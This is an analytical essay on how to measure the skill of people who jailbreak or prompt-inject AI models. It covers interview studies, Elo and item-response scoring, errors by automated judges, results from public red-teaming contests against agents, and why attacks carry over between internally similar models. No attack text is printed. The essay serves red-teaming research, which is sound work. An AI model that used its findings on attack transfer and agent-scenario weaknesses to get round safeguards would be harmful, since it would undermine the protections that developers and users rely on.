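In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people already known for adversarial testing (*Summon a demon and bind it*, 2025). They started with those most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each person to suggest others.

The group varied widely in occupation and education. Their jobs included penetration tester (someone hired to break into computer systems), research scientist, game designer, artist and inventory manager at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, two had no qualification beyond high school, and one had dropped out of community college. Scale AI's testers all had university degrees, a requirement that would have excluded at least three of these 28 people. However, being well known for jailbreaking doesn't prove that they were good at it.

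Their accounts of how they worked were more alike. Many were curious about what the models would do, and most attacked them for fun. They relied heavily on intuition, and one interviewee described making "snap judgments about what techniques will work". Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Most kept no organised record of their prompts or the results, though many thought they should.

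They also depended on each other. They swapped ideas on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, and even members of professional red teams collected techniques they saw on Twitter. One interviewee, who had published a round-up of ChatGPT jailbreaks, was anxious to explain that most of the examples were other people's.

This makes individual ability harder to define. If a tester usually starts from something a friend posted, some of their success comes from their friends' work. A trial in which applicants work alone, as Yu's participants did, would exclude that help. That might suit an organiser who wants to know how someone will perform in isolation on a confidential system, but it could underrate a person who does well in a team.

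The interviews can't show which of these habits help, because Inie and colleagues didn't measure anyone's performance and had no comparison group of people who had tried jailbreaking and failed. Unsuccessful testers may also be curious and keep messy notes. The study used grounded theory, a method for building a description from interviews before anyone tests hypotheses, so it wasn't meant to identify which habits help.

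### Gender, language and personality

Twenty-four of the 28 interviewees were men, partly because only four of the twelve people Inie and colleagues approached who weren't men agreed to take part. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) found a milder imbalance in a survey of chatbot users. Of the people surveyed, 28% had deliberately jailbroken a chatbot. Women were 42.2% of the whole sample but 26% of the jailbreakers, so they were roughly half as likely as men to have done it.

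That difference is in who takes up jailbreaking, and it gives no reason to expect a woman who applies for a testing job to do worse than a man. But an organiser who recruits only from online jailbreaking communities will see few women.

The studies that measured success don't settle whether demographics predict it. In Anthropic's crowdworker study, 115 of the 324 workers filled in a demographic survey, but Ganguli and colleagues collected the data anonymously and couldn't link the answers to the workers' attacks. Yu and colleagues studied 50 men and 42 women but don't break down the results by gender or age. The Scale AI testers were all native English speakers, so comparing them with one another can't show whether fluency helps.

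The nearest evidence on personality comes from attacks on ordinary computer networks. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) reports an experiment with human attackers in which researchers identified 1,964 uses of attack techniques from network logs. Stable differences between people accounted for 25.5% of the variation in how often they used the various techniques. Neither expertise nor demographics significantly predicted which techniques people used, but some psychological measures did. For example, people who were less swayed by negatively worded choices moved around less inside the network.

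If AI testers are similar, a psychological test might tell an organiser how an applicant would go about an attack. It is unclear whether the test would also identify the better attackers, because the analysis counted techniques rather than successful break-ins. About 71% of the recorded uses were reconnaissance, such as scanning a network, which a person can do at length without getting in.

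## How can a tester's skill be separated from the difficulty of the target?

A raw success rate depends on both a tester's skill and their choice of targets. Suppose Ana and Ben each make 200 attempts in a contest with one easy target and one hard one. Ana succeeds in 8 of 160 attempts on the hard target (5%) and 12 of 40 on the easy one (30%). Ben succeeds in 1 of 40 attempts on the hard target (2.5%) and 32 of 160 on the easy one (20%). Ana has the higher success rate on each target, but Ben wins the contest by 33 successes to 20.

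Testers also put more effort into some targets than others. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which 127 remote workers in the US attacked GPT-5-Mini, a hardened version of it, and the hardened version with a monitor checking its output. They averaged 33 attempts per task against the original and 52 against the hardened version. The share of tasks they succeeded in fell from 36.2% to 11.7%, roughly a factor of three. Their success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, nearly a factor of four, so they had partly made up for the harder target by trying more often.

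A statistical model can correct for the choice of target by estimating the testers' skill and the targets' difficulty together. It can also adjust for how much effort each tester made, if the organiser recorded this. The judge's mistakes are harder to correct afterwards.

### One score per player

RedTeam Arena is a public game in which players try to get language models to say particular "bad words". LMSYS's launch announcement, *RedTeam Arena*, treats each round as a match between a player and a pair of opponents, the model and the prompt that sets the task. LMSYS, which also ranks language models, calls its scoring method "extended Elo", after the chess rating system.

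Let the player's score be *a*, the model's *b* and the prompt's *c*. The player's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + e^{b+c}}$$

and the chance of losing is what remains:

$$1 - P = \frac{e^{b+c}}{e^{a} + e^{b+c}}$$

Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of success, and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a - b - c$$

The log-odds of success equal the player's score minus the model's score minus the prompt's score. If the player's score is 1, the model's is 2 and the prompt's is 0.5, the log-odds are −1.5, which is about an 18% chance of success. Each extra point on the player's score multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

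After every round, the scores move in proportion to how surprising the result was. If the player above wins, the surprise is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. With a learning rate of 0.1, the player gains 0.082 points and the model and prompt each lose 0.082. If the player loses, the scores move the other way by only 0.018, because the formula predicted a loss.

Extended Elo scores models and prompts separately, so 20 models and 50 prompts need only 70 scores. The separate scores also show whether a round was hard because of the model or the prompt. Ordinary Elo could be applied to the game by treating each combination of model and prompt as a separate opponent, but that would create 1,000 opponents, most with too few rounds for a good estimate.

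(The announcement codes a round as a win if the player "won (or forfeited)". This is probably a slip in the write-up. If the leaderboard really worked that way, players could climb it by giving up.)

Extended Elo would rank Ana and Ben in the right order. Ana's log-odds are higher than Ben's by 0.54 on the easy target and by 0.72 on the hard one, so her single score would exceed his by an amount between the two. This works because both of them attacked both targets. If one group of testers attacked only target A and another group attacked only target B, adding a point to A's score and to each of its attackers' scores would leave every prediction unchanged, so no one could tell from the data whether A was hard or its attackers were good.

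The same formula assumes that a tester's skill transfers fully across models. When two players face the same model and prompt, *b* and *c* cancel, so the difference between their log-odds is the difference between their scores, whichever model they face. Extended Elo must therefore rank players in the same order against every target, no matter how much data is used to fit it. Ganguli and colleagues made the same assumption about Anthropic's crowdworkers.

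The assumption that one fixed score describes each player has done poorly in other settings. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested it on eight sets of match results, from chess and tennis to votes between language models. They calculated ratings from one half of each dataset, then checked whether adding these to ratings fitted to the other half helped explain that half's results. If one fixed score per player fully explained the results, the extra ratings should have added nothing. They improved the explanation in all eight datasets, and in each the improvement was very unlikely to be due to chance.

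But Tang and colleagues also found that the simple ratings often predicted the next game better than richer ones. In tennis, with about 50 matches per player, Elo predicted better than a system that gives each player four numbers, because with so few matches the extra numbers were mostly noise. The richer system predicted better in the card game Hearthstone, where there were over 4,600 games for each of 27 competitors.

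Most testers in a contest face each target only a few times, so a leaderboard with one score per tester may well be the best available forecast of who will win next. Even if its forecasts are good, they are not evidence that skill transfers. Tang and colleagues also warn that Elo can produce an inconsistent ranking when the pairings are arbitrary, which is a concern wherever testers pick their own targets.

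### When skill depends on the target

Whether skill transfers becomes a question that data can answer once each tester has a further term for each target:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = g + s - b$$

Here *g* is the tester's general skill, *s* is their system-specific skill against this target, and *b* is the target's difficulty, including the difficulty of the task. Across testers, *g* varies with variance G and *s* with variance S. A tester's skill against target 1 is *g* + *s*₁ and against target 2 it is *g* + *s*₂. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to *g*, the two skills share only *g*, so their covariance is G. Each has variance G + S. The correlation between testers' true skill on the two targets is therefore

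$$\rho = \frac{G}{G+S}$$

If S is zero, the correlation is 1 and the model reduces to extended Elo. If G is zero, success against one target doesn't help predict success against the next.

Educational testing has used models of this kind for decades under the name item response theory, in which the chance of a right answer depends on a person's ability minus a question's difficulty. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) applies a version to both people and language models answering questions. It multiplies that difference by the question's "discriminability", meaning how much skill affects the chance of a right answer. A target that testers break mostly by luck would have low discriminability. This would narrow the gap between Ana's and Ben's chances of success but, unlike system-specific skill, could not put Ben ahead.

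Reading tests show an effect similar to system-specific skill. People who do well on one question about a passage tend to do better on the others about that passage than their general ability would predict, perhaps because they know the subject. A "testlet" model accounts for this by giving each person an extra term for each passage. *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (Luo, 2018) sets out the equation, which has the same structure as the one above, with the passage in place of the target. Examiners who leave out the extra term overestimate how reliable the test is. An AI contest has the same problem if it sets ten tasks on one chatbot and counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence about a tester.

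Estimating that term takes a lot of people. Luo simulated tests with at least 500 examinees, 30 questions and six passages, and some estimation methods still failed to converge when the sample was smallest and the passage effect was weak. Few red-teaming exercises have 500 active testers.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The study measured the models, not human testers. It found that three separate factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. This gives some reason to expect S to be above zero, because a tester who is good at disguising context would do better against a model that handles context-dependent harm poorly than against another model that is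 equally hard to break overall.

Nobody has published a good estimate of G and S for AI red teaming, but there are estimates for other skills. In *A generalizability study of the medical judgment vignettes interview*, two judges scored 29 people at three interview stations, each with a different scenario. Overall differences between people accounted for 41.7% of the variation in scores, differences in how each person did at particular stations accounted for 51.1%, and differences between judges accounted for almost none. Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.45 between scores at different stations.

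Each person visited each station only once, so the 51.1% includes any luck they had on the day. Having two judges doesn't show whether the candidate would have done as well on another occasion, because both watched the same performance. Interviews also differ from attacks on software. Still, S looks so large for people discussing three scenarios in one sitting that it would be rash to assume it is small for red teaming.

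### What a qualifier score is worth

An organiser sees a tester's score, which includes luck as well as skill. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people on that test, and so would recur if the same people took an equivalent test again. If luck adds a variance E, the reliability of a test on one target is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{G+S}{G+S+E}$$

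In an invented case, G = 1 and S = 0.5, measured in squared log-odds. The correlation of true skill between two targets is then 1/1.5, or 0.67. The qualifier has a reliability of 0.7, so E is about 0.64 and the total variance of the scores is about 2.14. An average tester achieves a given goal against the qualifying target 5% of the time, so their log-odds are log(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. The organiser admits the top tenth of scorers.

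If the scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. One standard deviation is √2.14 = 1.46 log-odds, so they average 1.755 × 1.46 = 2.57 log-odds above the mean.

Part of that lead is luck, since testers who got lucky are more likely to reach the top tenth. Only 0.7 of the lead reflects real skill against this target, so the group's mean skill is 0.7 × 2.57 = 1.80 above average. This shrinkage is called regression to the mean. A tester at that level has log-odds of −2.94 + 1.80 = −1.14, or a success rate of about 24%.

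Part of the remaining 1.80 is knowledge that works only against the qualifying target. The general part is 0.67 × 1.80 = 1.20. Against a new target of equal difficulty, the same tester has log-odds of −2.94 + 1.20 = −1.74 and succeeds about 15% of the time.

| Estimate for the selected testers | Log-odds above average | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifier score taken at face value | 2.57 | 41% |
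| Mean skill on the qualifying target | 1.80 | 24% |
| Mean skill on a new, equally hard target | 1.20 | 15% |

An organiser who took the qualifier at face value would expect 41% and get 15%. Selection has still tripled the success rate of an average tester, so the qualifier was worth running. (The rates are for a tester at the group's mean skill. The group's average rate would be a few points higher on both targets, because its strongest members raise the average by more than its weakest members lower it.)

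The drop from 24% to 15% depends entirely on the invented value of S. The rate on the new target would stay at 24% if all the skill were general and fall back to 5% if none were. The correlation of 0.45 from the medical interviews would give about 11%.

Now suppose the organiser tests everyone on both targets and compares the scores. Luck on one test is unrelated to luck on the other, so the scores share only G:

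$$r = \frac{G}{G+S+E} = \frac{1}{2.14} \approx 0.47$$

*Increased Prediction Accuracy in Wheat Breeding Trials* explains that plant breeders use the same formula to compare how wheat varieties do in two growing environments. The 0.47 also equals the true correlation times the reliability, 0.67 × 0.7. Two-thirds of the variance in testers' skill is general, but someone who saw only the 0.47 might conclude that most of the skill is system-specific. Dividing by the reliability corrects the error, but the organiser can't learn the reliability from a single round of testing.

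The correction also widens the uncertainty. With 50 testers, an observed correlation of 0.47 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.66. Dividing by 0.7 turns this into 0.31 to 0.94, so the skill could barely transfer or transfer almost completely. With 200 testers, the corrected interval is about 0.50 to 0.81.

Testing only the people who passed the qualifier, as at the 2024 NIST event, would lower the expected correlation. Within the top tenth alone, it falls from 0.47 to about 0.21, which an organiser could easily mistake for evidence that the qualifier was useless.

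### More targets or more time?

On the same figures, an organiser with limited testing time can measure general skill more reliably by spreading each tester's sessions across several targets. Five sessions on one target average out most of the luck but none of the system-specific skill, so the score has a reliability of 0.61 as a measure of general skill, and more sessions on that target could never raise it above 0.67. One session on each of five targets averages out both and gives a reliability of 0.81.

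*The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine* analyses a medical examination in which each candidate deals with two cases in front of two examiners. The exam's reliability is 0.42, and raising it above 0.8 would take 11 cases. Examiners accounted for only 3.5% of the variation in scores, so adding examiners would barely help. However, according to the study, the examiners may have agreed partly because they talked before recording their final marks.

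Low success rates make testers harder to measure. Some statistics packages calculate repeatability for yes-or-no results by dividing the variance between people by the sum of that variance and π²/3. With the figures above, this gives 1.5/(1.5 + 3.29), or 0.31. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* warns that this number applies to an unobserved scale underlying the results and shouldn't be used as the correlation between the results themselves. In the invented case, the correlation between a tester's results on two goals against the same target is only about 0.12.

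The reliability of an average over *n* goals, when single results correlate at *c*, is

$$\frac{nc}{1+(n-1)c}$$

At *c* = 0.12, reaching a reliability of 0.7 takes about 17 goals, not the five calculated from the misleading 0.31. If the goals were easy enough for an average tester to achieve half of them, *c* would be about 0.23 and eight goals would be enough. A very hard target is therefore poorly suited to identifying skilled testers, even if it is the one the developer most wants to test.

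### Judges and instructions

Chouldechova and colleagues also give a formula for how a judge's mistakes distort a success rate. If a judge accepts a share T of real successes and a share F of failures, a tester whose true success rate is α will have a measured rate of

$$T\alpha + F(1-\alpha)$$

If a judge with T = 0.8 and F = 0.1 scores both the selected tester, who succeeds 15% of the time, and the average tester, who succeeds 5% of the time, their measured rates are 20.5% and 13.5%. The gap between them shrinks from 1.21 log-odds to 0.50. An inaccurate judge therefore makes testers look more alike than they are, so a real difference in skill is harder to detect.

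Judges differ this much in practice. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judging model. The researchers then applied eight automated judges from those papers to the same outputs, which came from two automated attacks on two of Meta's Llama models.

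For one of the attacks, the first author also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand. By those labels it had succeeded on 4.2% of the Llama 2 responses and 5.0% of the Llama 3 responses, a difference well within chance. The automated judges' figures ran from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge, the HarmBench classifier, put Llama 2 at 4.4% and Llama 3 at 1.9%. Another, OpenAI Moderation, put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, which would lead a reader to the opposite conclusion about which model was weaker. (Only the second difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making many comparisons.)

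OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 successes it missed were fake news or similar. It also flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. A tester who specialised in misinformation would score badly under that judge and well under a more accurate one. If the organiser changed judges between targets, the tester's skill would seem to depend on the target, and the estimate of S would include the effect of that change.

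Even the same judge can give different results depending on where the organiser sets the pass mark. One judge in the comparison scored harm from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or above counted as success, and 1.3% when only a 5 did. One person made the hand labels, and Wan and colleagues present them as a reference point, not as the truth.

Testers who make more attempts are more likely to be credited with a false success. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failures, someone who submits 100 worthless attempts has a 63% chance of at least one recorded success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem with an automated method that tries a request up to 10,000 times, and concluded that much of the method's apparent success came from the judge's mistakes. Across 6,642 responses that people had labelled, four automated judges did only slightly better than chance on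 average, and their accuracy varied with the attack and the target. That sample was unusually hard because the researchers labelled only responses that another automated judge had already classified as harmful. The result doesn't mean that judges are close to guessing on ordinary refusals, but disputed responses like these often decide a contest.

Instructions also change results, and the simulation by Feffer and colleagues measured by how much, though only for automated attackers. A language model rewrote five real sets of instructions for three types of harm at three levels of detail. One attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions, refined them, and tried each against the five targets. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

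Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't, a gap of 0.50 log-odds, which equals half a standard deviation of general skill in the invented case above. If people responded in the same way, an average applicant given examples would score the same as an applicant without them who was better than about two-thirds of the field. Attacks succeeded 14.9% of the time with medium-length instructions, 18.0% with short ones and 19.2% with long ones. The effect of detail varied by target. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and 5.3% when they named a specific harm.

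After adjusting for features of the instructions, Feffer and colleagues found a variance in log-odds of 0.074 between targets, 0.046 between types of harm, and 0.021 between the original sets of instructions. The type of harm an organiser asks about therefore mattered nearly as much as which of these five systems the attacker faced.

People may react less strongly, since they can ask what an instruction means or ignore it. Feffer and colleagues also didn't assign examples and definitions at random. Some of the original sets of instructions had them and others didn't, so another feature of those sets may explain the difference.

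### An experiment that could measure transfer

To estimate S, an organiser needs the same people to attack several targets, each more than once. A tester's scores from two sessions on the same target with different goals share both general and system-specific skill, so their covariance across testers is G + S. Scores from sessions on different targets share only general skill, so their covariance is G. Subtracting the second covariance from the first gives S. In the invented case, scores would correlate at 0.70 between sessions on the same target and 0.47 between sessions on different ones.

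Without the repeat sessions, the organiser can't distinguish system-specific skill from luck. A tester who did well on target A and badly on target B may be particularly good at testing A, or may just have been lucky in that session.

The organiser should assign targets to testers at random and in random order. Random assignment keeps strong testers from being concentrated on one target and weak testers on another. Random order matters because testers learn as they go, so a target that everyone attacked last would look easier than it is. Each tester's sessions should also be on different days. If a tester attacked targets A and B in one sitting, a good day would raise both scores and could be mistaken for general skill. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) includes separate terms for the day and the test because a person's results on one day tend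 to rise or fall together. *Touchscreen-based finger tapping*, a study of a much simpler skill, measured repeatability separately within one day and between two visits for a similar reason.

Testers shouldn't know which model they are attacking. A tester who recognises a model can look up attacks that have worked on it, and may try harder against a famous one. Anthropic's crowdworker study shows that hiding the name is feasible, though an experienced tester may still recognise a model from its style. The developers also have to leave the targets unchanged until the last session ends.

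Every tester should have the same instructions and the same time for each goal. Without a fixed time, those who care most will spend longest on the hardest targets, as the testers in *IH-Challenge* did. Fast writers will still make more attempts in the same time. Organisers could reasonably count speed as part of skill, provided the records also let them calculate a success rate per attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers often can't correct a bad comparison afterwards unless they kept very detailed logs.

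The organiser should set new goals for each session and reject inputs that anyone has used before, so that testers have to write new attacks. A script can replay the successful inputs against the other targets to measure attack transfer separately. Testers would still carry their methods from one target to the next, which is part of what the experiment is meant to measure. They shouldn't share those methods with each other until the experiment is over, because one tester's score would then include another's ideas.

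The same judge should score every target, and people should check a random sample of its decisions on each target, including the failures. Where possible, testers should have goals that a program can verify, such as getting an agent to make a forbidden payment. This removes most of the dispute over what counts as harm.

Who takes part matters as much as the procedure, so the organiser should admit anyone willing, including people who would fail a qualifier. The choice of targets matters too, because S depends on which targets are compared. It would probably be small between two versions of one chatbot and larger between a chatbot and an email agent. An experiment with two chatbots and two agents could estimate both. It should also estimate a separate correlation for each pair of targets. The simple model treats G as a variance, which can't be negative, so it can't represent cases where people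 who do well on one target tend to do badly on another. The wheat researchers met this limit when the correlation between two environments fell to zero or below.

Such an experiment would take about 2,100 hours with 200 testers, four targets, two sessions on each target, eight goals per session and ten minutes per goal. That is less than half the estimated time that testers spent on Anthropic's 2025 bug bounty. The eight goals would give a reliability of about 0.7 if the organiser could find goals that an average tester achieves half the time. Four targets would give six pairs to compare.

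The test in *IH-Challenge* already had several of these features. Each tester attacked ten different combinations of system and task type, and most combinations were assigned to 17 testers. All three systems were versions of one model, so the results would provide little evidence about transfer between unlike targets. The published table gives only totals for each system, but grouping the test records by tester could give a first estimate of how far skill carries over when a developer hardens a model.

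## Do people who break one AI system also break others?

Many people have broken more than one AI system, since the largest contests let anyone attack a dozen or more. It is much less clear whether the people who do best against one model also do best against the next. Nobody seems to have run the repeated, randomised experiment that would answer this question for language models. The evidence comes mostly from two very large contests with almost no published information about individuals, and two small studies in which the same few people attacked several models.

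### Two contests and hardly any individuals

Gray Swan ran both contests on its Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the first, in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from eight developers between 8 March and 6 April 2025. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent simulated tools and a set of rules. One agent was a medical clerk that could open the records of any of 100 patients but was instructed to open only the current user's. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. Part of the $171,800 in prizes went to those with the most successful attacks, so anyone who found an attack that worked had a good reason to try it on every other model.

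The second contest, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, offered $40,000 over three weeks and drew 464 people, who attacked 13 models. Its 41 scenarios included 18 agents with tools such as email, 15 coding agents, and eight agents that operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. The organisers hid the models' names behind random aliases, which differed for each contestant and were listed alphabetically. The first alias was the default, so each contestant started with an effectively random model unless they changed it.

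Most of the models had between 130 and 160 contestants each. If that holds for all 13, the average contestant tried about four models, which is plenty of overlap to compare the same people across models.

Neither paper makes that comparison. Both give success rates for each model, pooled over everyone who attacked it. The closest thing to individual results is a chart in which Dziemian and colleagues show that the top 50 contestants accounted for about 88% of attempts and about 88% of successes. That is roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the other 414 people. Because the two shares are so similar, the heaviest users probably didn't succeed much more often per attempt than everyone else. They could still have been more skilled, if they spent more of their time on the hardest models. (The 50 people with the most attempts may also not be the 50 with the most successes.)

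Researchers could learn much more from the complete dataset, which Dziemian and colleagues gave to the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Each developer received only the attacks on its own models and on the open ones, so no developer can use its share to compare one person's results on closed models from different companies.

If the complete version identifies contestants, an analyst could check whether the people who did well against one model also did well against another. The random default would help, because many contestants' first attempts were probably against a model they hadn't chosen. But very few attempts against the hardest targets succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 was attacked about 12,000 times, with a success rate of 0.5%, or about 60 successes, so most of the people who attacked it must have had at most two. About 1,700 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro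 succeeded, enough to rank the people who attacked it most. An analyst could therefore tell fairly well who was good against Gemini, but only very roughly whether the same people were good against Opus.

The earlier contest gives one hint that contestants carried something over from one model to the next. OpenAI's o3 joined late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. By then, contestants had been practising on other models and might have become better testers, or they might just have saved inputs that had worked on those models.

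### A few people, three models

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, come closest to reporting results by person and model. They tested whether models are easier to jailbreak in languages with little text online. Sending a translated harmful request as a single message rarely worked. Whole conversations worked much better, so they took 55 that had succeeded for the Scale AI testers in Li and colleagues' study, machine-translated them into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, and had a program send them.

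Native speakers then worked from the same conversations. There were three testers for each language, including English, except Kiswahili, which had one. A tester corrected the opening message and carried on for up to ten messages, changing approach in response to the model's answers. The first five messages of the original served as a guide. Each tester did this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Flash and Grok. They got harmful output in 75.82% of conversations, compared with 59.84% for the automatic translations. (The paper's conclusion gives slightly different totals, 77.08% and 59.5%.)

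Individual testers differed widely in isiZulu and isiXhosa. The three isiZulu testers ranged from 29.17% to 78.79%, and the isiXhosa testers from 36.67% to 74.07%. The ranges were narrower in Afrikaans (86.67% to 91.03%) and English (79.49% to 93.75%).

Marx and Dunaiski don't report results by person and model, but they may have published some unintentionally in an appendix table. The table gives results by language and model, but most of its rows match the results of a single tester. In the isiXhosa row, 20 of 27 conversations (74.07%) produced harmful output, which is exactly the best isiXhosa tester's rate and well above the language's average of 58.02%.

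| Language | Gemini 2 Flash | GPT-4o | Grok | Total | Tester whose rate it matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 79.49% | Weakest of three |
| Afrikaans | 25 of 26 | 23 of 26 | 22 of 26 | 89.74% | None exactly (one conversation short of the best) |
| Kiswahili | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 63.33% | The only one |
| isiXhosa | 5 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 74.07% | Best of three |
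| isiZulu | 8 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 78.79% | Best of three |

The table probably shows one person per language. If so, all five people broke each of the three models at least half the time. That is not very impressive, because a program sending the automatic translations succeeded 59.84% of the time.

The best isiZulu tester's success rates on the three models add up to 236 percentage points. The weakest isiZulu tester averaged 29.17%, which adds up to about 88 points if they had the same number of conversations with each model. The total gap is therefore 149 points. The gap on any one model can be at most 91 points, because the best tester's highest rate was 91%, so the weakest tester must have done worse on at least two of the three models. The same calculation for isiXhosa gives a gap of 112 points, which also has to involve at least two models.

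This is the best available evidence that differences between testers carry over from one language model to another, but it is weak. The testers decided for themselves whether each conversation had produced harmful output. A strict tester would score lower on every model than a lenient one, even if they were equally good at jailbreaking. Differences in fluency in written isiZulu or patience with a repetitive task could also make one tester score consistently lower than another. The comparison also uses only the highest and lowest scorers from a group of three. If the published average for isiZulu is a simple mean of its three testers, the remaining tester scored about 77%, so there may have been two similar testers and one who struggled.

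### Seven experts and four models

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) used more experienced testers to test a defence against prompt injection. The defence turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it. Models can read the picture, but they are less likely to follow instructions in it than the same instructions in ordinary text.

The researchers hired seven expert red teamers through a specialist company for about $20,000. The experts spent 144 hours attacking simulated banking assistants built on four models, with and without the defence. They could see each assistant's replies and the tools it had used. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 (13%) worked against at least one model, with or without the defence. That is about one working strategy every 22 minutes of tester time.

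The researchers then tested these 386 strategies on 42 combinations of a banking task and an attacker's goal. A combination counted as broken if at least one strategy succeeded.

| Model | Broken without the defence (of 42) | Broken with the defence (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 5 |

As a group, the seven experts broke all four models in both conditions, but the table doesn't show whether each expert did. It would look the same if one person had found every attack that worked on Opus and the other six had found none. Zhang and colleagues collected the attacks but no data about the people who wrote them, partly for ethical reasons. Labeling each attack with an anonymous tester ID would have been enough to show whether the people who broke one model also broke the others.

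It would also help to know how many of the 386 strategies beat two or more models. In the published total, a strategy that worked only on Haiku counts the same as one that worked on all four models.

Haiku's result depends heavily on an extra instruction from the researchers, which said that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. In the trials they report without this instruction, no attack succeeded, often because Haiku postponed payments that were missing details. An expert who breaks Haiku under one set of instructions might therefore fail under another.

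### Why old attacks work on new models

Angell and colleagues studied when an input that breaks one model also breaks another, using 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They applied 33 jailbreaking strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs, and collected ten responses to each input from every model. An automated judge scored each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

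If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the scores for one input on one model, then

$$\text{strength} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{10}}{10}, \qquad \text{success} = \max(s_1, \dots, s_{10})$$

An input that scores 0.9 once and 0 the other nine times has a strength of 0.09 but a success of 0.9. The researchers asked how well an input's strength on one model predicted whether its success on a second model would reach 0.5.

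The answer depended on how similar the two models were internally. Angell and colleagues measured this similarity by giving both models 10,000 harmless prompts and recording the numbers that each model computed partway through processing them. For each prompt, they listed its 100 nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the other prompts that the model represented most similarly. The similarity score is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in either. If the models share 60 of every 100 neighbours, the score is 60/140, or 0.43.

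Strength predicted success well for every pair of very similar models, but for only some of the less similar pairs. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This correlation could have another cause, so the researchers also made models more similar on purpose. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with the first model's own refusals of harmful ones. The training data included none of the other model's responses to harmful requests. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models agreed on about 59 of every 100 neighbours, up from 44. In all three pairs, strong jailbreaks for the trained model became more likely to work on the model it had imitated. This is good evidence that similarity helps cause attack transfer, at least among open models of up to 27 billion parameters,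 the largest in this part of the study.

Attacks from the contests carried over much better from more robust models to less robust ones than the other way around. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all 13 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. The 276 that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen model succeeded 0% of the time on Opus (to the nearest percent) and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on less robust models.

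Even 44% is higher than it looks, because attacks often fail when repeated on the model they first worked on. On the Claude and GPT models, the repeat success rate was at least 50% but well below 100%.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more basic weaknesses, which other models share. That may be true, but contestants could also improve an input on easier models before trying it on Opus, so some of the attacks that beat Opus may have already worked on those models.

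*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found the same asymmetry in 2025 and also that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. This fits Angell and colleagues' findings on similar models, though nobody measured the internal similarity of the closed models in the contest.

### How a file of inputs imitates skill

Saved inputs add up in the same way as repeated tries. Suppose a tester has three, each with a 44% chance of working on a new model, the lowest rate for attacks that had beaten Opus. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 82%. The tester would probably "break" the second model without having a single new idea. With ten inputs and a 1% chance for each, the rate from Qwen to Sonnet, it is only about 10%. (A person's inputs tend to resemble each other, so the true chances are probably lower.)

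The order in which a tester attacks models affects how to interpret the results. A tester who breaks a weak model and then a much stronger one has probably done something new, because inputs that break the weak model seldom work on the stronger one. If the strong model came first, the tester may just be reusing old inputs.

In an extreme case of this, the organisers of the 2025 contest replayed 4,700 of its best attacks on 19 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that ten tries were enough to break most of the models in nearly every scenario. Anyone who had those attacks would therefore look like an expert on all the models, whatever their own skill.

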